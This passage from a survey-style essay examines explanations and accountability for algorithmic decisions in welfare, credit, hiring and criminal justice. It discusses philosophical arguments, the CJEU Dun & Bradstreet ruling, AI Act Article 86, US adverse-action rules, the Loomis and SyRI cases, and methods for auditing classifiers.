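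The medical argument is harder to apply to welfare fraud. Patients can usually refuse lithium, and doctors prescribe it for the patient's own benefit. A claimant cannot refuse to be scored, and the welfare office scores her mainly to protect public money. Medical researchers can also count deaths, whereas a fraud model predicts what officials recorded. A trial could show that the model found more breaches than caseworkers did, but if officials had mislabelled honest mistakes as fraud, the trial would repeat the error.

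### Reliability without understanding

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, put the case for testing in a more general form. If a process gives trustworthy results most of the time, people are justified in believing its results even if nobody can follow the process. They call this view computational reliabilism and accept four kinds of evidence for reliability:

- comparisons of the system's results with known solutions and experimental data
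- checks on whether a result depends on some arbitrary simplification in the model
- the record of earlier successes and failures
- the judgment of experts

They also doubt that explanations can create trust. A heat map comes from another algorithm, so a doctor who relies on it needs a reason to trust that algorithm too. This is a good objection to untested post-hoc explanations, but it does not apply to a list of three rules, which a person can check without a second program. An institution can also check a counterfactual explanation by changing the record and running the model again.

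*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI*, in the journal Hastings Center Report, replies that even approximate explanations can make clinicians more accurate and help them justify their decisions. The experiments Haag pooled only weakly support the claim about accuracy.

A reliable system may become less reliable when circumstances change. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, imagine a program that has learned to diagnose serious cancer when a scan is unclear and the patient lives near a toxic factory. Then the factory closes. Suppose 200 of a hospital's 10,000 patients live nearby and have unclear scans, and the program diagnoses serious cancer in all of them. Before the closure, 120 of these diagnoses are correct, but some years later only 40 are. The program's overall accuracy has fallen by only 0.8 percentage points, which the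 hospital could easily overlook, but its error rate for these patients has risen from 40% to 80%. Retesting would expose the fault if someone thought to check the results for this area separately. If the model were readable, staff could see that it was using the patient's postcode.

Véliz and colleagues add that only randomised trials can reveal some kinds of overtreatment. If a surgeon removes a tumour that would never have grown, nothing in the patient's record shows that the operation was unnecessary. They also note that aspirin works the same way every year, while many algorithms change as they receive new data.

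Durán and Jongsma do not claim that a reliable result settles what to do. Suppose an algorithm warns that a premature baby is likely to develop a dangerous infection. Two doctors may both believe the warning and put the baby's safety first, yet one gives antibiotics immediately while the other waits for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. The same issue arises in the invented benefits office. However reliable Model 1's scores are, they cannot establish that 0.30 is the right threshold, because that depends on how many innocent people the office is willing to investigate to catch one more fraudster.

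Durán and Jongsma therefore want doctors to keep making the decisions. Blackman, who reviewed the medical debate, is also persuaded by the case against opaque algorithms that act alone, but not by the case against all medical AI that lacks explanations. Human oversight may protect patients less than this suggests. In the earlier X-ray experiment, clinicians made the final diagnosis, but biased models still reduced their accuracy.

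### Whether we ask more of machines than of people

Judges and loan officers give reasons for their decisions, but they cannot describe what happened in their brains. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* that critics of opaque algorithms therefore apply a double standard. They quote a researcher who thinks a human credit checker is more likely to give a loan to a well-dressed young applicant than to an unshaven one. A loan officer influenced by an applicant's appearance would be unlikely to say so in a refusal letter, and might not even know it.

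Psychologists have good evidence that people can sincerely give reasons that had nothing to do with their choice. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs and asked which face they found more attractive. Sometimes the researchers secretly handed over the other photograph and asked the participant to explain the choice. Participants noticed no more than about a quarter of the switches. When they missed one, they explained a choice they had not made, sometimes by mentioning a detail that only the face they had rejected had.

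Zerilli and colleagues think explanations of algorithms should resemble the ones people give each other. They borrow the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between explaining behaviour by physics, by design, and by beliefs and desires. If Mary stays in on Saturday night because she overspent last week and is saving for a home, her friends learn more from that reason than they would from a description of her neurons. In the same way, they argue, a claimant needs the main reasons for a result rather than a list of weights. They are not against a right to explanation, but they criticise a House of Lords committee that in 2018 opposed using AI systems with a substantial impact on people's lives unless the systems could give a "full and satisfactory explanation". Human officials could not meet that standard either, at least if it requires an account of their inner workings.

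But Mary's explanation is useful only if money kept her at home. In the earlier example, an office could write "you moved recently and have an irregular income" to the woman under either Model 1 or Model 2, but a regular income would have cleared her only under Model 1. A short explanation must therefore accurately describe how the result depended on the reasons it mentions. Language models can write reasons that sound just like Mary's but omit the influence of race. A prejudiced manager can do the same, so the comparison with people is fair, but it hardly justifies accepting such reasons from either.

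The double standard may exist partly because we wrongly believe we understand how other people decide, and so demand more explanation from algorithms. Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues think so, according to Young's (2022) description of their research for the British Psychological Society.

Hill's *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* defends the higher standard for AI. Hill accepts that humans may be just as opaque, but thinks their hidden processes are fairly stable and similar from person to person, so we know roughly what to expect. Opaque AI systems, he argues, vary much more, change quickly, and may discriminate in new ways that nobody is looking for. Arcuschin and colleagues found unexpected influences on language models' decisions, which gives this worry some support.

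But human decisions are less uniform than Hill suggests. In *Refugee Roulette* (2007), Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag reported that one immigration judge in Miami granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants, while another in the same court granted it to 88%. An applicant assigned to the stricter judge could not have predicted her chances from general knowledge of human nature.

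A more important difference is that people can answer questions and take responsibility. A tribunal can show an official a missing payslip and ask whether it would have changed her decision. She may answer dishonestly, but she can also admit a mistake, and her employer can discipline her. A classifier can do none of this, so a person must answer for its results. But an institution can run a classifier a thousand times, changing one fact each time, which nobody can do with an official who remembers the case. This makes classifiers easier to investigate than people in some ways, but only for someone with access to them.

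### Reasons people can act on

Kate Vredenburgh argues in *The Right to Explanation* (2022) that people are owed reasons even for accurate decisions. She is concerned with institutions that have power over people who cannot realistically avoid them, such as welfare offices and credit bureaus. These people have an interest in what she calls informed self-advocacy, the ability to present their interests and values to decision-makers and to pursue them within the institution. They need to know the rules to plan ahead, and to object to a past decision they need to know which rule produced it and what is supposed to justify that rule.

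For the woman scored by Model 1, a suitable explanation would be "We investigate people who have moved in the past year and have an irregular income, because past investigations of such people found more errors". She could check both facts in her record. If she planned to move again, she would know that moving could lead to an investigation. She could also object that the rule singles out seasonal workers, who often have to move for work. Her Shapley values would not reliably help her do any of these things.

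Rebecca Wexler's *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* (2018) describes the case of Glenn Rodríguez, a New York prisoner with an excellent record of rehabilitation. The state's parole board refused to release him after he received a high COMPAS score. He discovered that an official had answered a question on his form incorrectly, but the company behind COMPAS kept the weights secret, so he could not show how much the error had affected his score.

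Vredenburgh's argument applies equally to an official who refuses to state her rules, so it is not a double standard. But publishing a rule may help people cheat, and an institution might have to give up some accuracy to have a rule it can state. Vredenburgh considers these drawbacks tolerable, but they will vary. The benefit will vary too, since people can plan around some rules but can only protest against others, such as one that counts their age. An institution with a real fear of fraud might disclose details to advisers that it would not publish, since an adviser could sometimes use them on a claimant's behalf.

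In *Epistemic Injustice and Data Science Technologies* (2022), John Symons and Ramón Alvarado identify a different wrong. They build on the philosopher Miranda Fricker's work on epistemic injustice, which means wronging someone as a person who knows things, as a jury might by disbelieving a witness because of his accent. Symons and Alvarado argue that data-driven systems can also reduce people's standing as knowers or sources of testimony, and that this matters morally even if it does them no other harm. If a parole board trusts a score that no one can examine over a prisoner's account of himself, he has no way to restore his credibility.

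Believing a score over a person is not always unjust. A lender may reasonably give more weight to a well-tested score than to an applicant's promise to repay, and Symons and Alvarado accept that some harms to people as knowers are not unjust. Their argument is more persuasive when someone knows a relevant fact that the system cannot take into account. For example, a claimant may be the only person who can tell the office that she missed her appointment because she was in hospital.

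Opacity can also make it harder for people to understand what is happening to them. Hill cites Silvia Milano and Carina Prunkl, who argue that algorithmic profiling can take away the resources people need to interpret some of their experiences. Suppose ten employers use the same hiring software and all reject the same applicant. If she never meets the others it rejects for the same reason, she may conclude that she is bad at her job.

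### A rule can be clear and still make no sense

The lawyer Andrew Selbst and the computer scientist Solon Barocas separate two problems in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (2018). A model is inscrutable if it is too complex for people to follow. It is nonintuitive if people can follow its rule but cannot see why anyone would use it. For example, the retailer Canadian Tire found that credit card customers who bought felt pads for their chair legs almost never missed a payment, the New York Times reported in 2009. If a lender published a rule that gave applicants five points for buying felt pads, they could all follow it but would still wonder why the pads affected their loan.

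People tend to explain such a pattern with a story. Perhaps customers who protect their floors are careful people, and careful people pay their bills. The story could be true, but people could make up an equally good one for a pattern that arose by chance. They may also reject a real pattern because they cannot think of a story for it. Selbst and Barocas therefore argue that, besides asking whether a model's rules seem sensible, we need a record of how it was built, including what the designers were trying to predict, what data they used and which alternatives they considered.

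Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Reasons, Values, Stakeholders*, makes a similar point with Nora, a job applicant whom a company rejects on the advice of a classifier. Most explanation methods show which of Nora's features mattered or how the trained model handled them. But the result also depended on the training data, the learning procedure and the choice of features. For example, if the company had trained the classifier to predict good performance reviews instead of how long employees stay, the classifier might have recommended Nora on the same CV.

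In Rotterdam, a record of this kind could have shown that only 52 people in the training data were under 27, and that the "yes fraud" label included honest mistakes. Journalists needed about two years to obtain the model and work out facts like these. The record would be too long for a letter to a claimant, and the institution would still write it, but lawyers and journalists could check it against the data.

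Mittelstadt and colleagues draw on research in philosophy and the social sciences to argue that everyday explanations are contrastive, selective and social. A person usually wants to know why an office chose her rather than her neighbour. She expects to hear about the most relevant differences, and may then ask another question. A letter with a fixed list of reasons does not allow for further questions. Mittelstadt and colleagues want developers to build interactive methods that make it easier to discuss and contest decisions.

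Even a good explanation may not give people any power. In *Seeing without Knowing* (2018), Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford list ten limits of transparency as an ideal. For example, an institution can disclose so much that nobody finds the important parts. Disclosure can expose vulnerable people to harm, and a system may have changed by the time outsiders examine it. People may also learn of a wrong and be unable to do anything about it. Ananny and Crawford recommend examining the whole arrangement of people and technology, not only the program.

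Amsterdam's Smart Check supports them, since the benefit recipients and advocates the city consulted knew enough to object but could not stop the pilot. In the American hospital case, by contrast, the researchers' access led to change because the manufacturer was willing to act on their findings.

### When the explanation lies outside the model

Some of a model's results are hard to understand without knowing about the society in which it operates. In *Beyond Model Interpretability*, Smart and Kasirzadeh (2024) call an explanation that includes this knowledge socio-structural. They begin with an example from the philosopher Alan Garfinkel. A teacher decides in advance to give one A, 24 Bs and 25 Cs. Mary gets the A, and someone explains that she wrote an original and thoughtful exam. This explanation is incomplete, because several students could have written such an exam but only one could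 get an A. Mary got it because her exam was the best and the teacher had limited the number of As. Similarly, the person in the earlier example missed out on the programme because they ranked 250th and there were only 200 places.

Their main invented example is a technology company whose hiring model keeps recommending men over women for senior posts. A SHAP explanation says that one man scored higher than one woman because his ten years of leadership experience added 0.4, while her seven years added only 0.2. Auditors then find that 85% of the executives in the training data were men. They also find that the model deducts 0.1 per year for career gaps longer than six months:

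| | Share with a career gap | Average gap | Deduction for an average gap | Average deduction across everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 40% | 2.5 years | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Men | 10% | 1 year | 0.10 | 0.01 |

The average deduction for career gaps was therefore ten times as large for women as for men. Many of the women's gaps came at the age when people have children, and Smart and Kasirzadeh attribute this pattern to the expectation that women will do most of the childcare. SHAP could have shown the deduction for a gap, but not why women have more gaps.

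This kind of explanation suggests different remedies. The company could limit how much continuous experience can add to a score, or add training examples of successful executives who took time off. It could also require a person to review any candidate who loses more than 0.2 for career gaps, which at 0.1 per year means anyone with a gap of more than two years.

Socio-structural explanations work best for patterns across groups. They may not explain why a particular woman lost to another woman, or even to a man if she never took a break. A company could also misuse them by blaming society for a deduction it chose to keep. Smart and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that these explanations require sociological expertise and are not always useful. At least parts of them can be tested. The auditors could remove the deduction, score everyone again and see how much of the difference between men and women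 disappears. They could also ask candidates why they took time off.

### The case against explanations for affected people

Some legal scholars think that explanations from algorithms could do affected people more harm than good. In *The Case Against Explainability*, Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023) begin with four functions of giving reasons in law. Having to give reasons makes judges think more carefully, helps people appeal, and treats them as autonomous persons. It also strengthens judges' authority, because people accept decisions more readily when they come with reasons.

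The paper argues that algorithmic explanations mainly serve to make people trust a decision, which they can do even when the decision is bad. An algorithm does not worry about its reputation or think harder because someone may ask for reasons. A typical SHAP chart gives experts a clue, but it does not give a layperson an explanation to use in an appeal. It is also unclear whether a machine can show respect for anyone's autonomy. The paper cites a survey of research up to 2017, which found that work on explanations that persuade users or increase their trust had grown sharply, while work on showing how systems function had levelled off or declined.

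The warning about authority is consistent with the experiments in which people trusted empty explanations about as much as real ones. But the argument about careful decisions leaves out the people who build and approve a classifier. Although the need to give reasons could not restrain the model in Amsterdam's pilot, it did restrain the official who stopped the pilot. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues say such effects on the people around a model are probably small and deserve more research.

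Their complaint about charts also does not apply to every explanation. An ordinary claimant can understand an explanation such as "with a regular income we would not investigate you, whatever else is on your record", and could use it in an appeal. They admit that they offer no alternative to explanations. If an office stopped explaining its results, a claimant would have even less to appeal with.

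### Which of these claims can be tested

An institution could test whether its explanations help people or merely reassure them. It could send three versions of a decision letter to random groups of 1,000 people and have independent reviewers check every decision. Suppose 100 decisions in each group turn out to be wrong, and people appeal as follows:

| Letter | Appeals against wrong decisions | Appeals against right decisions | All appeals |
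|---|---|---|---|
| Gives no reason | 20 of 100 | 90 of 900 | 110 |
| Reassures but does not inform | 10 of 100 | 45 of 900 | 55 |
| States the rule and the facts used | 50 of 100 | 45 of 900 | 95 |

An office that counted only the total would choose the reassuring letter, even though that letter leaves 90 of the 100 mistakes unchallenged. Experiments on explanations have more often measured trust than successful appeals, so they cannot show how often explanations protect people in the way Vredenburgh hopes. Experiments could also test the claim that a score makes officials discount people's testimony, by giving officials identical statements from claimants with different scores attached.

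Some technical results support the critics. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that SHAP values can be no better than a guess at the effect of changing an input, so an institution cannot assume they help people plan. Predictive multiplicity, the existence of several equally accurate models, weakens the argument that accuracy is enough. To learn why a lender chose one of those models, a rejected applicant needs the kind of record that Selbst and Barocas recommend.

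Rule lists a few lines long predicted new arrests about as well as COMPAS did, which is evidence against the broad claim that accuracy requires opacity. Explanations can be useful when they hold for all similar cases, because they can then tell people what would happen if they changed something, although such explanations are difficult to produce for large models.

Experiments cannot settle how much accuracy an institution should give up to provide reasons. If a readable model is one percentage point less accurate than an opaque one, it makes 100 more mistakes in 10,000 decisions. Some people would get a worse decision so that all 10,000 could know the rule. Whether that is fair depends partly on how serious the mistakes are and how many could be corrected once people knew the rule.

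## Holding someone to account for a classifier's decision

Knowing the rule helps a refused applicant only if somebody has to respond when she objects to it. The political scientist Mark Bovens (2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a regulator or an elected council. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. A bank that sends a rejected applicant her Shapley values has explained something, but it is not accountable to her if she cannot question anyone about them and the bank faces no consequences when they are wrong.

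### Why it is hard to find someone responsible

In *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum describes four barriers to holding people accountable for what computers do. One of her examples is the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, some of them fatal. The software contained errors, but the manufacturer had also left out hardware safeguards that earlier models had, and operators had grown used to obscure error messages. When many people contribute to a harm, it is hard to say who should answer for it, a difficulty Nissenbaum calls the problem of many hands.

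People also treat bugs as a fact of life, so a software error seems to be nobody's fault. They blame the computer, as when a clerk says the system made a mistake. Software companies own their programs but use licences to disclaim liability for the harm those programs cause.

A. Feder Cooper, Emanuel Moss, Benjamin Laufer and Nissenbaum argue in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) that machine learning strengthens these barriers. A developer may take data from one organisation and a trained model from another, then sell the result to an employer who sets the threshold. In the lawsuit against Workday, the company says that its customers control hiring, while the applicants say that its tools rejected them.

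In ordinary software, a bug is a departure from what the programmer intended, but a classifier that is 90% accurate gets one case in ten wrong even when it works as designed. Its makers can therefore describe any particular mistake as an expected statistical error. This excuse is weaker than it sounds, because expected errors can be foreseen. If an office's own tests show that its classifier will flag 980 innocent people, a council can ask before the launch why that number is acceptable and what the office will do for those people.

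People can more easily blame the computer when it seems to make judgments, and experiments by Bigman and colleagues suggest that companies attract less blame when an algorithm discriminates than when a person does. It is now possible to own data and model weights, as well as code, without being liable for the harm they cause.

Nissenbaum's proposed remedies included strict liability, which makes a producer pay for the harm a defective product does even if nobody can prove carelessness. An EU directive moves in this direction by making manufacturers liable for defective software placed on the market from December 2026. But it covers injury, damaged property and lost data, so it would not help someone denied a loan by a faulty classifier.

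### A phone contract for ten euros a month

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a leading European judgment on explanations, the Court of Justice of the European Union considered the case of a woman, known as CK, who asked why a mobile phone operator in Austria had refused her a contract costing €10 a month. The operator had relied on an automated credit assessment by the company Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which had rated her as not creditworthy enough.

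CK relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing, with exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions that a law authorises. Where a company relies on the contract or consent exception, the person can still demand human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

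The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give CK this information. The company went to court, arguing that a trade secret exempted it from telling her more than it already had. It had given her a score and explained that certain socio-demographic data had received equal weight. In October 2019 the court found that this was not enough for her to understand how the score was produced.

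That decision became final, but the company told CK nothing new. The city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the decision, still found that the company had done its duty. CK sued again, and a Vienna court appointed an expert to work out what the company had to disclose. The expert listed CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value the company had assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. So that CK could check this information, the expert also wanted a list of the scores the company had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

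The Vienna court had also noticed that the information the company gave CK showed very good credit, while the actual assessment had found her unable to afford €10 a month. The company appeared to have explained a different result from the one that lost her the contract. The court therefore asked the Court of Justice, which interprets EU law for national courts, how much information CK could demand and whether she had to be able to verify it.

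The Court of Justice first dealt with a similar case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. *Case C-634/21 OQ v Land Hessen (CJEU)*, a case note, explains that the agency used algorithms to compute the score but did not itself decide whether to grant credit. The agency could therefore say that it had made no decision, while the lender could say that it did not know how the score worked. In December 2023 the court held that computing the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender draws strongly on the score. This addresses the problem of many hands by placing a duty on the organisation that can explain the score.

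In February 2025 the court ruled in CK's case that people have a right to an explanation of how an automated decision about them was made and what result it produced. The company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, concisely and in a form she can understand, even if the calculation is complex. If the actual assessment differed from the result CK had received, the company must also explain the difference.

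The court held that sending a complex formula, or describing every step of the calculation, would not satisfy the duty, because neither is concise and intelligible. It suggested that a national court might accept an explanation of how much a change in the person's data would have changed the result. This is the kind of counterfactual explanation that Wachter and colleagues proposed in 2017.

The court was right that a long formula explains little to most people, but the expert had asked for it so that CK could check whether the company's account was true. CK discovered the mismatch only because it was glaring. If the company had sent a plausible explanation that did not match its model, such as her short credit history, she would have had no way to tell. An institution could do more by giving a short explanation to the person and the formula to someone who can test it. Both would fit on one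 page if the formula were as short as Model 1.

A national court that accepts a single counterfactual may also let the company choose which one. The judgment does not require several, although Wachter and colleagues recommended providing more than one. It also does not require the company to say whether the advice would still hold if something else in her record changed.

### Who weighs a trade secret

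The judgment partly addresses the problem of verification by requiring outside review. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or someone else's personal data must give the material to the data protection authority or a court, which decides case by case how much the affected person may see. Austrian law had generally excluded access that would compromise a trade secret, but under the judgment EU law does not permit such a rule.

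*Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a legal commentary, points out that consumers still have no right to get protected information directly, but considers the ruling a first step because credit agencies had long refused to disclose how they weight people's data. A&O Shearman's *CJEU Issues Judgment On Balancing The Right Of Access* (2025) expects questions about when companies must consult the authorities, and more work for authorities as a result. An authority that receives a model with thousands of weights needs staff who can test it, and the ruling does not provide them.

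The court did not award CK a contract or compensation. According to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the national court must decide the case itself. By then more than five years had passed since CK won the ruling that Vienna declined to enforce. Few people would pursue a €10 phone contract for so long, so the right will protect people mainly when companies comply without a lawsuit or an authority acts for many people at once.

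### The right to an explanation in the AI Act

The GDPR right covers decisions based solely on automated processing, which leaves out many decisions in which an official reviews a score. Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, is broader in this respect. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, it covers a decision that an organisation takes "on the basis of the output" of certain high-risk systems, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can demand a clear explanation of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The organisation that used the system must provide this explanation, so it cannot simply refer her to the supplier.

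Many systems used for hiring, credit and access to public benefits count as high-risk, but an office might argue that selecting people for a fraud check is different from assessing their eligibility. Article 86 also applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right (*Article 86 right to explanation of individual decision making*). An article from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that this may limit its practical effect, because the GDPR already provides a similar right. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, campaigned for Article 86 and is more hopeful about it in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026). It argues that people cannot challenge a decision if they do not know why it went against them.

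On its face, the right to an explanation in Article 86 already applies, though this is hard to establish. In July 2026 the EU adopted an amending law, the AI Omnibus, which postponed many duties for high-risk systems. According to the National Law Review, the rules for systems used in employment and credit assessment, among others, moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. But according to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, the postponement covers only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and the European Commission's *Article 86* shows that the right to an explanation is in Chapter IX. The general starting date is still 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026).

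The first obstacle is that the rules that classify a system as high-risk are in Section 1 of Chapter III, which the EU postponed, so an employer could argue that no system yet has that status. The second is a transitional rule in Article 111, which the Omnibus also amended. For high-risk systems already in use when the postponed chapter takes effect, the Act will apply only if their design changes significantly after that date. Read literally, this rule exempts every hiring or credit system now in use, at least until December 2027. Public authorities must bring their systems into line by August 2030 even if the design doesn't change.

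A claimant could reply that lawmakers who wanted to postpone Article 86 would have listed it. The argument is reasonable, but a court would have to accept it over the wording of Article 111. Until one does, someone refused credit by an automated score has a safer claim under the GDPR. The *Enlightenment 4.0 Consumer manual* (2025), from Austria's social affairs ministry, contains a model letter that people can send at no cost to request an explanation under Article 86.

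The GDPR may change too. Article 22 currently gives people a right not to be subject to automated decisions, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed replacing this with a list of conditions under which organisations may make them. Under the proposal, a company could rely on the exception for contracts even if a human could have made the same decision. The proposal was separate from the AI Omnibus, and the law adopted in July 2026 does not amend the GDPR. The United Kingdom has already relaxed its own version through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which allows significant automated decisions in most cases if the organisation provides safeguards, including a way to contest the decision.

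### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

Since the 1970s, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rules have required American lenders that refuse an application to state the specific principal reasons, or to tell the applicant that she can request them. Saying only that she did not reach the lender's minimum score is not enough. The lender must give the reasons it actually used, but it need not explain how or why a factor counted against her. According to the official commentary on the rules, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

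The commentary also describes two acceptable ways to pick the reasons from a points-based score. The lender can look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who only just passed, or furthest below the average of all applicants. These can give different answers. Suppose an invented lender requires 80 points and refuses a woman who has 45:

| Factor | Her points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
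|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 30 | 45 |
| Late payments | 10 | 28 | 30 |
| Length of credit history | 15 | 22 | 25 |
| Total | 45 | 80 | 100 |

Her largest gap is 18 points for late payments when she is compared with people who barely passed, and 25 points for income when she is compared with all applicants. The lender may lawfully list either reason first in the letter. In a points system, these gaps are the applicant's Shapley values with the sign reversed, so choosing a comparison group means choosing a baseline. If she wants to know what to improve before reapplying, the people who barely passed are probably the more useful comparison.

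In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency that oversees much of consumer lending, told lenders that they could not use an algorithm so complex that they could not give specific and accurate reasons. The following year it warned them against ticking the closest reason on a sample form if it was not the true one. The duty to give reasons comes from the statute and its rules, so it would still apply if the agency changed its guidance.

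Enforcement has been less stable. In an internal memo in April 2025, the bureau planned to halve its examinations of companies and leave more of the work to the states. In July 2025 Massachusetts reached a $2.5 million settlement with the student lender Earnest over its automated lending decisions. The state alleged, among other things, that Earnest had sent applicants inaccurate reasons for refusal. A borrower's protection may therefore depend more and more on which state she lives in.

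### Two courts and two secret models

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered whether a judge may use a risk score that the defendant cannot examine. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to two lesser charges connected with a drive-by shooting. His sentencing report included COMPAS scores that rated him a high risk, and the judge mentioned them when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he could not challenge the scores because the developer of COMPAS kept the weights secret.

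The court rejected his appeal because he could check the answers on his questionnaire and, in its view, the judge would have imposed the same sentence without the scores. But it barred judges from using COMPAS to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and required them to give other reasons for the sentence. It also required reports that include a score to warn that the method is secret, that scores describe groups, and that some studies have raised concerns about racial disparities.

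Checking the answers is useful but insufficient. Glenn Rodríguez found an error on his form but could not show how much it mattered. The warnings are also of limited use, because a judge can learn from them to be cautious but not how much to discount a particular score. Shirley Abrahamson, one of the judges, wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem in the case.

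A Dutch court treated secrecy very differently in a case about SyRI, a government system that linked records on subjects such as work, benefits, taxes and housing to flag people for possible fraud. Authorities had used it in poorer neighbourhoods. Civil society organisations and two individuals challenged the law behind it. The government refused to reveal the risk model or its indicators, arguing that people might adapt their behaviour, and gave the court no information to verify its description of the system.

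In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life. The court accepted that the state has good reason to fight fraud, but it could not check how the model worked or whether it discriminated, and the law did not provide enough safeguards to make up for this. Secrecy had disadvantaged the defendant in Wisconsin, but here it weakened the government's case, because the government had to justify the intrusion and had withheld the evidence that might have done so. The government did not appeal. The ruling applied only to SyRI, and Rotterdam went on using its own fraud model until 2021.

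The people SyRI flagged were not automatically told, and someone who does not know about a decision cannot ask for reasons. Katyal (2019), in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, describes the same problem in private advertising. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) accused Facebook of letting employers show job advertisements only to men. The ACLU's lawyer found it hard to identify plaintiffs because users did not know which advertisements they were missing. Organisations that can sue over a whole system, as they did in The Hague, are especially important in such cases.

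### What the law asks for and what explanations can deliver

These laws ask for different things, and post-hoc explanations suit some of them much better than others:

| Legal requirement | What could meet it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| How a change in the data would have changed the result (suggested in CK's case) | a counterfactual, tested by running the model again | may fail if anything else changes |
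| The procedure and principles actually applied (GDPR) | a readable model, or an explanation that holds for all similar cases | hard to produce for a large opaque model |
| The principal reasons for a refusal (United States) | a ranking of feature attributions | depends on the comparison group |
| The system's role in the decision (AI Act) | a description of who saw the score and what they did with it | depends on the institution's honesty |

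Feature attributions are a particularly doubtful way to explain the principles a model applied, because the woman in the invented example of the benefits office had the same Shapley values under Model 1 and Model 2.

No explanation algorithm can supply the last item in the table. If an official approves 99% of the model's recommendations within a minute, the affected person would learn more from that fact than from any attribution. The office could find it in its own logs. These duties also don't require the institution to show that its rule is justified, which Vredenburgh thinks is part of what people are owed.

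### What an audit can establish without an explanation

An auditor can learn a lot about a classifier without being able to explain why it gave anyone a particular score. For its 2016 investigation of COMPAS, ProPublica used a public records request to get the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Florida, then checked who was arrested again within two years. Among people who were not rearrested, COMPAS had rated 44.9% of Black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants as higher risk. The company that developed COMPAS replied that the same score meant about the same chance of rearrest for both groups. Both claims can be true, as with the conflicting measures in Amsterdam, and both can be checked without access to the weights.

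Error rates by group require outcomes, which institutions often record only for the people they investigate. Suppose that an office flags 100 of 1,000 people in each of two groups and finds fraud in 40 cases from each. Its records look perfectly even. The auditor then has officials check 200 people at random from the 900 in each group whom the classifier did not flag:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
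| Fraud among the 100 people flagged | 40 | 40 |
| Fraud in 200 random checks of the others | 2 | 10 |
| Estimated fraud missed among all 900 others | 9 | 45 |
| Estimated share of fraudsters caught | 82% | 47% |

A fraudster in group A is much more likely to be caught than one in group B, which nobody could have learned from the flagged cases alone. The estimates are rough because there are so few checks, and the checks intrude on people the office had no reason to suspect. DWP could not fill in the bottom three rows for its own model because it has no programme of random checks on advances.

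An auditor can test whether a feature such as gender affects decisions by running each record through the classifier twice and changing only that feature, as the journalists did with the Rotterdam model. If she draws 300 records at random and no decision changes, she can be about 95% confident that changing the feature would alter fewer than 1% of decisions, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. The test does not rule out discrimination through related features, such as career gaps.

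The method works without the institution's cooperation if outsiders can submit applications. In 2004 Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan reported sending about 5,000 fictitious CVs to American employers. Those with white-sounding names led to a call about 10% of the time, compared with 6.5% for otherwise similar CVs with Black-sounding names. The test works equally well whether a person or a classifier reads the CVs, so outsiders can use it without knowing which does.

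Checking the target means comparing what the model predicts with what the institution cares about. Obermeyer and colleagues did this and found that a hospital score used spending as a measure of need. They needed medical records that the score's designers had not used as a target, so an auditor who receives only the model and its training data might miss the same fault.

An audit can lead to improvements even when the auditor never sees inside the model. In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published error rates for three companies' gender classifiers and found the most mistakes on darker-skinned women. When Deborah Raji and Buolamwini tested the companies again about a year later, the error rates for this group had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Two companies not named in the first audit had error rates of 22.5% and 31.4% for the same group. This suggests that being named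 in public helped, although the comparison is not a randomised trial.

An audit of this kind cannot show whether a particular woman's flag was a mistake. If a third of the flags in her group are wrong, she has grounds to ask for a careful review, but the reviewer still has to look at her case.

### Access, and who pays the auditor

What an auditor can establish depends mainly on what she is allowed to see:

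| The auditor has | She can | She still cannot |
|---|---|---|
| letters and records that affected people give her | compare stated reasons with people's records | tell how typical these cases are |
| a way to send records and read scores | test single features and counterfactuals | calculate error rates |
| past cases with their outcomes | compare error rates and check the target | know the outcomes of cases nobody investigated |
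| the weights, training data and design records | find thin samples, bad labels and rejected alternatives | settle whether the use is justified |

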